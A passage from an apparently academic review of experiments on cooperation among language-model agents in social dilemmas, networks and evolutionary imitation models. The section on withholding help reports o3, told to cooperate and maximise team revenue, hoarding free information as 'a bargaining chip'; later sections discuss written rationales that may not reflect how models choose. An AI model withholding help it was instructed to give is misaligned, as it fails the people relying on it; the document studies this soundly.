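Reciprocity can produce this kind of amplification. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability a, plus 0.7 if its partner cooperated in the last round, and a change in wording raises a from 0.1 to 0.2. Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, the agent's cooperation rises from 45 to 55 per cent. When two copies of the agent play each other, their cooperation rate settles at a / (1 − 0.7), so the same change raises it from 33 to 67 per cent. Wording can therefore have a large effect in a population even when agents respond strongly to one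 another.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of public goods games, retold the game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.79 of 20 tokens in this version, compared with 18.71 in the original, while o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still mostly defected. The new version was run only once. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that its models divided into egoists and altruists under every prompt it tested. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) found that sensitivity to the prompt differed between models, with no consistent pattern across model families. A model may therefore remain cooperative under one rewording but not another.

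### Personalities on a network

Some experimenters use wording to make copies of one model behave differently. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) gave agents the 16 personality types of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Each type came with a short description, and some descriptions mention valuing "harmony and cooperation". Most of the paper's experiments used a small Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters.

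Qiu first had every pair of personality types play 20 rounds. "Feeling" types cooperated 76 per cent of the time and "thinking" types 22 per cent. The average across all types was 49 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for agents given no information about either player's personality. Removing the record of earlier rounds left the average at 49 per cent. Agents that saw the record may still have reciprocated, because returning cooperation raises the average, returning defection lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out.

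Qiu then placed 50 agents on networks. Unlike agents on the lattices and rings described earlier, they made a separate move against each neighbour. Each round has three steps:

- The program works out what share of each agent's neighbours cooperated in the last round.
- For each link, it asks both agents for a move. The prompt contains the agent's own personality, the payoffs, the history with this neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and a line about the whole neighbourhood.
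- It records the moves and adds up each agent's payoffs across its links.

Only the prompt's line about the neighbourhood connects an agent's separate games. When Qiu removed it, the share of links with mutual cooperation fell from 48 to 24 per cent on the network where everyone had four neighbours. The differences between networks also nearly disappeared, as one would expect if the pairs were playing independently.

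These network figures count only links on which both agents cooperate, so they are not comparable with the 49 per cent in pairs. Each link pays its two agents a total of 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so the average payoffs imply that agents chose to cooperate about 67 per cent of the time with the line and 43 per cent without it. But removing the line takes away both the neighbours' cooperation rate and the statement that the agent is in a network. Keeping the line and changing only the percentage would show whether agents responded to their neighbours' behaviour.

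Giving some agents a personality also affected agents without one. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, mutual cooperation was 68 per cent when Qiu gave the five best-connected agents feeling-type personalities, and 28 per cent when those agents had a thinking type. Neighbours could see the personality labels, so they may have responded to them as well as to the hubs' moves. In a separate test, agents without a personality cooperated more with partners labelled as feeling types.

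Qiu attributes the higher cooperation on the regular network to its clustering, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be linked to each other. The paper's measurements contradict this, since the regular network had a clustering coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a network with less cooperation.

### Recognising a familiar game

A model that has read about the prisoner's dilemma may recognise the game and play tit-for-tat from memory. Tit-for-tat is a form of conditional reciprocity, so the model's moves would look the same as those of any agent reciprocating in that way. As in the dispute over data leakage in naming games, recognition would explain where the rule came from, but not whether the agent responds to its partner. Recognition matters because the model might not respond the same way in a game it does not recognise.

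Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had two copies of each model play the game, disguising it further at each step. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, and the percentages are average cooperation rates.

| Version of the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name; moves still "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
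| Payoffs doubled and raised by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated as long as one move was called "Cooperate", despite the instruction to maximise their own payoff. The smallest model defected when the prompt named the game but did not do so reliably when the prompt gave the same payoffs without the name, so it may have been recalling the textbook solution. Its intermediate percentages are very uncertain because each disguised condition had only three to five sampled runs.

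The researchers also estimated the smallest model's probability of cooperating after each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. With the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", this estimate rose above 0.9 in the late layers before falling again, but the late rise disappeared when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". On six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time.

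Models can also misidentify the game. Lorè and Heydari report that GPT-4 often described other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. This may be why the model never cooperated in the business version of Snowdrift.

Researchers usually take three precautions, each of which deals with only part of the problem.

| Precaution | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels, such as colours | The word "cooperate" causes cooperation | The model recognises the payoff table or prefers one colour |
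| Altered payoffs | The model recalls an answer tied to familiar numbers | The model recognises the order of the payoffs |
| Comprehension questions | The model cannot read the rules or history | The model understands them but does not use them when it plays |

Colour labels like those of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues remove the moral meaning of "cooperate" but could lead agents to favour one colour. Randomly swapping the labels between runs, as Affonso did with his option names, averages out such a bias.

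*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied all payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and found that cooperation changed with the scale, and that the size of the change depended on the language of the prompt. Because the scale of the payoffs can itself affect cooperation, a change after rescaling is not enough to show that the model had memorised the original game.

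Comprehension questions would have revealed Llama 2's trouble with counting letters in the naming game, but not GPT-4's failure to use its correct predictions in the Battle of the Sexes.

### Crossing wording with history

Agents with the same instructions behave differently depending on what their partners do, so wording alone does not decide their behaviour. Llama 3 70B always cooperated with its copy in the named game, but against Llama 3 8B, which defected, it cooperated in no more than about 5 per cent of rounds. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 usually returned cooperation and rarely cooperated after a defection. Wording may set how cooperative an agent is at first and how strongly it responds to events in the game, but the response itself depends on those events.

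Measuring both influences requires an experiment that combines every wording with every history. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, came close with GPT-3.5. They wrote three role descriptions for each of five groups of agents. A cooperative agent might be a community organiser, and a competitive one a "ruthless equities trader". Each agent played six-round games against partners that always defected, always cooperated, or played tit-for-tat with a first move of either defection or cooperation. The prompt told all agents, even the altruists, to earn as much money as possible and to stay in their roles.

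Average cooperation ranged from 34 per cent for competitive roles to 67 per cent for altruistic ones. The researchers' statistical model implies roughly the following cooperation rates for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with the two tit-for-tat partners.

| Role | Partner starts with defection | Partner starts with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 21% | 38% |
| Selfish | 23% | 46% |
| Control | 38% | 69% |
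| Altruistic | 49% | 85% |

Roles changed both how much agents cooperated and how much their cooperation depended on the partner. Cooperation varied with the partner by 17 percentage points for competitive agents and by about 37 for altruistic ones. The role accounts for about 54 per cent of the variance among the eight cooperation rates, the partner for 42 per cent, and differences in how agents in each role respond to partners for the remaining 4 per cent.

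These shares apply only to this set of roles and partners. Milder roles would reduce the share due to wording, and more similar partners would reduce the share due to the partner. From the second round on, tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move, so part of the partner's apparent effect comes from the agent itself.

Incidental wording mattered too. Phelps and Russell randomly varied labels, capital letters, the order of the options and whether the agent had to explain its choices. According to their model, an average participant in the control group would cooperate 38 per cent of the time with a partner that starts by defecting. A participant made one standard deviation more cooperative by these features and the exact role description would cooperate 62 per cent of the time. This difference is nearly as large as the effect of having a partner that starts by cooperating.

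Some roles almost eliminated agents' responses to their partners. In the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the partner had no statistically significant effect on selfish or competitive agents, and altruistic agents cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every partner. Cooperative and control agents still responded to their partners.

An instruction can also change what models consider when they judge others. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to judge donors and told them to maximise cooperation. All the tested models moved towards image scoring, which disregards the recipient's reputation.

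A cleaner experiment would replace live partners with invented histories. For an agent on the lattice, five goals could each appear with zero, one, two, three or four cooperating neighbours in the last round. With 100 replies per combination, this takes 2,500 calls to the model. The researcher could then fit

log-odds of cooperating = level for this goal + slope for this goal × number of cooperating neighbours

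If wording decides everything, the slopes will be zero and only the levels will differ. If wording changes only the starting level, the slopes will be equal and positive. The researcher should present each goal in several paraphrases and formats, to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of formatting such as a bullet list. The researcher should then run whole populations with the same prompts, because feedback between copies can turn a small difference in level into a large difference in cooperation.

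## Do agents reason about other players, and does that reasoning change their moves?

Agents that simply reciprocate and agents that reason about others both respond to past moves, the former directly and the latter by treating them as evidence, so these responses cannot show which kind an agent is. A more informative test keeps the history the same and changes something else that matters for predicting the partner's moves, such as how long the game is likely to last, what kind of player the partner is, or what the partner gains by reacting in a certain way.

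### What the length of a game should change

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the match ends after each round with a fixed probability, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while one that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round.

| Chance that the match ends after a round | Expected rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
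|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

The two totals are equal when the chance of ending is 50 per cent. An agent that maximises its payoff and expects retaliation should therefore cooperate in the first two cases and defect in the last. An agent that copies its partner's last move has no reason to change its strategy between cases.

Payne and Alloui-Cros, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs and probabilities in evolutionary tournaments. Each began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other, and after each of five phases the program increased the numbers of high-scoring strategies at the expense of low-scoring ones. The prompt gave the language models the payoffs, the chance of ending and the history of the match, told them to maximise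 their total score, and asked for a written rationale followed by a move. In the tournaments with the more advanced models, they cooperated at these rates:

| Chance that the match ends after a round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, which is good evidence that it responds to the expected length of the game. About three quarters of all moves in such short matches are first moves, when the agent has no history to react to, so reciprocity and payoff-biased copying can't explain most of the change. Gemini may have reasoned that its partner would rarely get a chance to retaliate, or it may have learned from its training text that players defect in short games.

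The smaller drop between 10 and 25 per cent is harder to interpret because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, the mix of partners differed, and a payoff-maximiser facing tit-for-tat had no reason to defect more.

GPT-4o mini moved in the wrong direction. In one rationale, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance of the game ending, then recommended cooperating to build trust. It died out in that tournament, which ended with 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a strategy that defects first and then plays tit-for-tat.

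*CoopEval* found that the length of the game made little difference to cooperation in its repeated prisoner's dilemma. But it varied the chance of ending only between 10 and 30 per cent. That range is below the break-even point of 50 per cent for its payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), so even an agent that calculated perfectly would not have changed its behaviour.

### Does Gemini recognise its partners?

Gemini's cooperation rate rose to 92.5 per cent in a further tournament against GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy from past moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini cooperates more when it realises that its opponents are not simple automatons.

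The conditional rates suggest a simpler explanation, that Gemini would cooperate more with any partners that defected less, whether or not it recognised what they were. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99.2 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the earlier tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending. Gemini did forgive somewhat more often after a partner had exploited it, 9.1 per cent of the time instead of 3.4, but one tournament is not enough to attribute that to recognition.

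Gemini's rationales show that it can identify some strategies. Against a player that alternated between cooperation and defection, it described the pattern, predicted a defection and defected. But it also noted that defecting would earn more even if the prediction was wrong. Defecting earns more in any single round, so only a prediction about how the partner will react later can justify cooperation, and this player alternated regardless of what Gemini did.

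The agents' written rationales often mention time and opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code about a tenth of the nearly 32,000 rationales. By one count, Gemini referred to the length of the game in 95 per cent of its rationales and GPT-4o mini in 76 per cent, but the breakdown by tournament gives only about 70 and 58 per cent. Gemini and GPT-4o mini each discussed their opponents in about three quarters of cases, but the coders used different definitions. One required a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves. "They cooperated, so I will too" would count under the looser definition, although it describes plain reciprocity.

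### More reasoning, less cooperation

Several studies have found that agents cooperate less when they reason for longer, even though reasoning about other players might be expected to help them find cooperative solutions. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado gave GPT-4o a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them to a pool, which the program doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write 15 reasoning steps before choosing, it contributed in 33 per cent of trials.

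They then compared models with and without extended reasoning, where the model works through a problem at length before replying. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated in the following numbers of trials out of 100.

| Models | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0 |
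| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 |

In this game, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200. Keeping them earns 100 points more whatever the partner does. Game theorists call such a move dominant, and an agent can find it from its own payoffs without predicting what the partner will do. In one trial of the public goods game, GPT-4o made a dominance argument in five steps. It clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of cooperating, worked out the consequences of defecting, compared them, and considered uncertainty while ensuring its own self-interest.

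A dominance argument also depends on the player's goal, which Li and Shirado's prompts did not specify. In that trial, GPT-4o assumed self-interest without being told to. A model could equally choose to maximise the total for both players, and the same calculation would then favour cooperation. The models in the table seem to differ in the goal they assume, since DeepSeek-V3 defected without extended reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated even with extended reasoning. Training is a likely source of this difference, although the experiment does not show which part of training matters.

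DeepSeek-R1 did not consistently maximize its own payoff. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about points should accept any positive offer. DeepSeek-R1 had never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it demanded an average of 22 points in this game, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time throughout, but o1 cooperated more over time when it played with GPT-4o. Keeping the points is the dominant choice in any single round, so reasoning about each round in isolation cannot explain the increase. o1 must have responded to the other players, by reciprocating their contributions or by trying to keep them contributing.

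### When others can punish

Reasoning about reactions matters more when players can punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

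If all seven agents join the same group, a contributed token returns 1.6 / 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so withholding it saves about 0.77. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant choice in any round without sanctions. When sanctions are possible, a single punishment token cancels the gain from withholding almost four tokens, so the best contribution depends on whether the others are likely to punish.

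| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices for the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 100% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 70.5% |

The reasoning models contributed less than Llama and GPT-4o, but more reasoning did not consistently go with less cooperation. Across o3-mini's three reasoning settings, the average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning, although the high setting had only one run and nearly 30 per cent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

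In the rationales that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print, the cooperative model, Llama, discusses others' reactions at least as much as the free-rider, o1-mini, does. Llama writes that a large contribution may influence how others reward or punish it. It also writes that contributing raises the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. That is wrong if others' contributions stay the same, so Llama's cooperation may rest partly on a mistake about the payoffs. o1-mini predicts that the others will not contribute more without sanctions and contributes nothing, but in a single round that choice would be best even if the prediction were wrong.

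### Defection without written reasoning

The recent models in *CoopEval* consistently defected in single-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled, according to *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde's account for the Cooperative AI Foundation. *CoopEval* tested Gemini 3 Flash in both modes, and without reasoning the model returned only its decision. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the games.

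The prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, so the models did not have to choose a goal. This may be one reason GPT-4o cooperated much less than in Li and Shirado's experiment. *CoopEval* suggests that developers now train even models without extended reasoning on reasoning text written by other models. Such a model could have learned to choose the dominant move without writing out the argument for it.

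Reasoning mode also made little difference to how well Gemini did in repeated games. On the scale where universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1, Gemini averaged 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. Its moves may still have differed between the two modes, but these averages are not evidence that it needed written reasoning to sustain cooperation.

Two of the games in *CoopEval* are more useful for detecting whether agents predict each other's moves, because defection is not dominant for every player. In its version of the trust game, the first player chooses whether to invest and the second simultaneously chooses whether to share the returns.

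| First player's choice | Second player shares | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | First earns 10, second earns 10 | First earns 0, second earns 20 |
| Do not invest | First earns 6, second earns 2 | First earns 4, second earns 4 |

The second player always earns more by keeping the returns than by sharing them. The first player should invest only if it thinks the second is more than 50 per cent likely to share. A first player that refuses to invest may have predicted from the second player's payoffs that the second player would keep the returns. But a cautious player that made no prediction would also refuse, because investing can leave it with nothing.

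In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both players earn that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Naming 4 is at least as good as naming 5, whatever the other player names. If nobody names 5, then 3 is at least as good as 4, and repeating the argument leaves only 2. A player who follows all these steps has to assume the other player follows them too.

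However, 2 is also the best choice against a partner who names a price at random. It earns 3.50 on average, compared with 3.25 for naming 3, 2.75 for naming 4 and 2.00 for naming 5. Choosing 2 therefore does not prove that a model reasoned through several steps. The model may also have remembered the textbook solution.

Researchers could test whether agents predict the other player's choice by changing only that player's payoffs. If the second player in the trust game earned 5 instead of 20 for keeping after an investment, and 1 instead of 4 for keeping without one, sharing would become dominant. A first player that predicts its partner's choice should then switch to investing, while one that looks only at its own payoffs, or just avoids the risk of earning nothing, should not.

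### Withholding help that costs nothing

When helping is free, a dominance argument cannot explain why an agent refuses to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model work on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, and other agents held most of them. Requesting and sending pieces was free, and the sender kept its copy. The agents were prompted to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate.

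To find out why groups performed badly, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, a program requested every missing piece and the models decided whether to send it. In another, the program answered every request, and the models only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number completed by a program playing perfectly.

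| Model | No automation | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini understood the task but withheld information. This conclusion is less convincing for o3-mini, which answered 94.6 per cent of requests when agents made them themselves, but whose output fell by two thirds when a program made the requests. In every round, the program asked every agent that held a missing piece of information, so o3-mini may have had trouble with the number of messages.

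Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3 per cent of o3's private notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". This is reasoning about how others will react, but it suits a market better than a team whose members all have instructions to share. o3 may have predicted that its partners would give information only in return for something, which was not absurd given that they were copies of o3. But a bargaining habit learned in training could produce the same notes without any such prediction.

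Paying agents $1,000 for every piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49 per cent of the maximum. A completed task earned $10,000, so an agent that valued its bargaining position could still have had reason to withhold pieces. The large effect of this small bonus suggests that o3 did not value its bargaining position highly, or that it took the bonus as a sign that the experimenters wanted it to share.

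### Does the written reason cause the move?

The evidence from rationales and private notes cannot by itself show that a model's reasoning changed its move. A model may write a prediction and base its move on it, but it may also favour a move from the start and write a reason that fits. A single feature of the prompt, such as a recent defection, may also produce both the reason and the move. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that models may rationalise their choices, but consider the patterns consistent enough to be meaningful.

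Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationale is the decision process. They point out that the model writes the rationale and the move in one reply. Each new word depends on the text before it, so the rationale can influence the move only if it comes first. Even then, the order doesn't show how strong the influence is.

After a defection, GPT-4o mini retaliated in 76.2 per cent of the cases in which its rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and in none of the others. This correlation would appear even if the rationale had no effect on the move, because a model that is about to retaliate will naturally explain itself by describing what the opponent did.

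Payne and Alloui-Cros's most interesting evidence that reasoning changes moves comes from mistakes. In a match with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that the expected length was 4 rounds, when it was 1.33, and then cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. In another match, GPT-4o mini wrote that both players had always cooperated, although its partner had just defected, and then it cooperated again. The researchers argue that a model that chose its move before reasoning would more likely have defected. But two examples can't rule out that GPT-4o mini misread the history before it wrote anything, or that Gemini made up a longer game to justify cooperating.

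An experimenter can test the rationale by changing it while leaving the rest of the prompt alone.

| Change | What happens if the rationale drives the move |
|---|---|
| Remove the rationale | Moves change |
| Replace it with unrelated text of the same length | Moves change about as much as when it is removed |
| Reverse the prediction in it | The move changes to fit the new prediction |
| Correct a mistake in it | The move changes to fit the correction |

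GPT-4 began taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes when Akata and colleagues made it predict its partner's move first. In Li and Shirado's experiment, requiring GPT-4o to write out 15 reasoning steps cut its contributions by about two thirds. The content of the steps may not have caused the drop, because asking for a list of steps also changed the format of the reply, and format alone strongly affected some models in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced contributions by 57.7 per cent. But the model may have changed its answer because the request implied that the first one was wrong.

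Other experiments removed text that agents had written earlier, but they also changed other things, so the effect of removing the text is unclear. Yadav and colleagues deleted agents' past private notes along with the public messages and the record of everyone's revenue. o3's output rose by 22 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent, and either change could be due to any of the three deletions. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote assessments of their partners and used them to decide whom to meet again. Removing any component of this system lowered cooperation, but some components determine who meets whom or what agents hear about each other, so the drop can't be attributed to the written assessments alone.

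Researchers can also check whether agents' moves match their stated reasoning. *CoopEval* reports cases in which GPT-4o recognised a dominant action but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which shows that an agent can analyse a game correctly and still not act on the analysis. A match is less informative, especially in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the best reply whether the agent predicts cooperation or defection. The trust game is better suited to this check because the first player's best choice depends on what they predict the second player will do.

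In none of these experiments did researchers reverse a prediction or correct a mistake in the model's reasoning and then let it finish its reply. Gemini's error about the length of the match would be a good first test. An experimenter could take the original prompt, insert the rationale with the expected length given as either 4 or 1.33 rounds, and collect a hundred moves for each version. The rationale would have to end before it recommends a move, because the model might otherwise just follow the recommendation. If Gemini cooperated much more often after reading 4, the stated length would have influenced its moves. If it defected equally often in both versions, its original mistake would probably not explain why it cooperated.

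## Does an imitation equation predict what agent populations do?

Research on language-model agents uses the imitation equations of evolutionary game theory in two ways. Some researchers build imitation into their simulations, so a program copies successful strategies and the language model only supplies the behaviour to be copied. In these simulations, the spread of high-earning strategies does not show how agents revise their own behaviour. Other researchers let agents play without a copying rule and compare the results with the equations' predictions.

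### Users who copy each other's assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users whose AI assistants play social dilemmas for them. Each user has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gives it one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. For each attitude and game, the models wrote 512 strategies in advance, first in plain language and then as code. Each assistant plays one of these strategies, which can depend on how many opponents cooperated in earlier rounds but not on which ones.

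In each generation, the program forms random groups of 4 or 64, and every user's assistant plays four games of 20 rounds. Each user then meets another at random and copies that user's model and attitude with the probability given by the Fermi rule. The new assistant draws a fresh strategy from the set for that model and attitude. Willis and colleagues assume that users can tell each other which assistant they have and how well it does, but seldom know its exact strategy.

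They used three games. In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless too many of them harvest intensively. The table gives averages at the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0 (the lowest possible total) to 100 (the highest).

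| Game | Group size | Users with the Collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91 |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15 |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of Collective assistants and earn a lot, which makes others more likely to adopt their attitude.

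This works only because the models wrote conditional strategies. In a public goods group of four, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor. If assistants either always contributed or never did, free-riders in random groups would earn 0.5 more per round on average, whatever the mixture, and copying would eliminate the contributors. But Claude's most typical Collective strategy contributes whenever at least half its opponents contributed in the last round, and less often otherwise. If 40 per cent of users are Collective, about 18 per cent of random groups of four have at least three such assistants, which is enough to keep them all contributing, while almost no random group of 64 is at least three-quarters Collective.

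GPT's most typical Selfish strategy starts by contributing nothing. It stops contributing for good once fewer than half its opponents have contributed for two rounds in a row, so a group of these assistants never contributes. GPT with the Selfish attitude made up 65 per cent of users in the public goods game with groups of 64. These assistants spread under the Fermi rule, but their earnings depended on how the models had programmed them to respond to others.

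Assistants labelled Selfish can still cooperate. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, 41 per cent of users had Gemini assistants with the Selfish attitude, yet welfare reached 91. When Willis and colleagues raised β from 1 to 4, the Collective share in this game fell, but welfare rose because more users switched to Gemini.

### Would real users copy success?

The copying assumption is easier to defend for users than for the assistants themselves. People and firms may well switch to an assistant that earns more, however it chooses its moves, and the equation would then describe how customers move between assistants.

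Copying also makes more sense here than on a lattice, where earnings depend on a player's own neighbours. If partners are random, a user who adopts a successful assistant faces the same mix of opponents as its previous user and can expect similar earnings.

The particular rule is less realistic. Willis and colleagues scale earnings to lie between 0 and 1 and set β to 1. When a user with the highest possible earnings meets one with the lowest, the higher earner would therefore still switch 27 per cent of the time. Real customers are unlikely to do that. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and preferences unrelated to payoffs.

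These omissions do not necessarily change which assistant becomes most common in the long run. With an earnings advantage of 0.1, a user of the worse assistant copies the better one 52.5 per cent of the time, and a user of the better assistant copies the worse one 47.5 per cent of the time. In a large population, this difference would take the better assistant from 10 to 90 per cent of users in about 90 generations if the advantage stayed constant. But if switching cost more than 0.1, users who weighed the cost would not switch, and the better assistant would not spread. Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk, not precise forecasts.

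### Imitation built into the agents

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies selection to written strategies. It is a different study from the similarly named one on restaurant bills mentioned earlier. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, following strategies written in English, French or Hindi. The experimenters imposed replication and mutation on these texts over 100 generations, and GPT-4o turned each text into moves.

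Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, which have a few highly connected hubs. It varied widely on complete networks, where everyone plays everyone, and on stars, where one central agent plays all the others. More cooperative strategies earned more on most networks but not on complete networks or stars, which fits the theory. On a complete network, cooperators and defectors meet the same partners, and on a star all the outer agents share one partner, so cooperators cannot gain by clustering.

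The French populations fluctuated most, the Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and the English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies. The Hindi drift may have come from mutation rather than selection. If a language model writes the mutations, it could make Hindi strategies less cooperative regardless of their payoffs, much as rewriting may have raised accuracy in the arithmetic market without selection. Copying strategies at random, rather than by payoff, in each language would test this.

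Imitation can also be part of the formula that governs each agent. With this design, de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, gave each of 40 networked agents a propensity to cooperate between 0 and 1. After every round, a program adjusts this number using three influences:

- Social learning, with a weight of 0.40, pulls the agent towards its neighbours' average propensity, more strongly if they earned more. The Fermi rule sets the strength.
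- Reinforcement, with a weight of 0.35, pulls it towards a target that rises with its own payoff per neighbour.
- Advice, with a weight of 0.25, pulls it towards the move that Llama 3.3 70B recommends.

The language model has little influence on an agent's strategy. For an agent with average settings, one recommendation from the model closes about 1 per cent of the gap between the agent's propensity and the recommended move. The recommendation affects the current move more, closing about a quarter of the gap.

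The reinforcement formula also favours cooperation by construction, because its target depends on how much the agent earned, not on what it did. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns the highest possible payoff, and the formula then pulls it towards a 0.92 propensity to cooperate. Ordinary reinforcement would make it more likely to defect again.

For comparison, de Curtò and de Zarzà ran a version in which only the model's advice changed an agent's propensity. Over ten runs, final cooperation was 60.8 per cent with the full formula and 59.6 per cent with advice alone, not a significant difference. But cooperation fluctuated more with the full formula (standard deviation 0.061, compared with 0.006 for advice alone). They conclude that imitation and reinforcement keep the population adaptive.

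Chance can explain the fluctuation. If 40 agents each cooperate independently with probability 0.6, the cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 0.077 from round to round, even if no agent adapts. With advice alone, the agents' probabilities of cooperating moved to 0 or 1, so their choices were no longer random and the fluctuation nearly vanished.

In round 30, the researchers set six agents' propensity to cooperate to zero. In the main run with the full formula, cooperation fell from about 68 to 45 per cent and was back at 63 per cent after eight rounds. With advice alone, it dipped from 55 to 50 per cent, then settled at 52.5, a net loss of one cooperator. The researchers describe this as a failure to respond, but it could equally count as resilience. The test changed agents' moves but not the payoffs, so it can't distinguish imitation from reciprocity, because reciprocators would also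 cooperate less after some of their neighbours began to defect.

### Why larger payoffs strengthen selection

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* also compares agents' unforced play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an imitation model, using ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original. Under the replicator equation, the population would follow the same path at every scale, but at a different speed.

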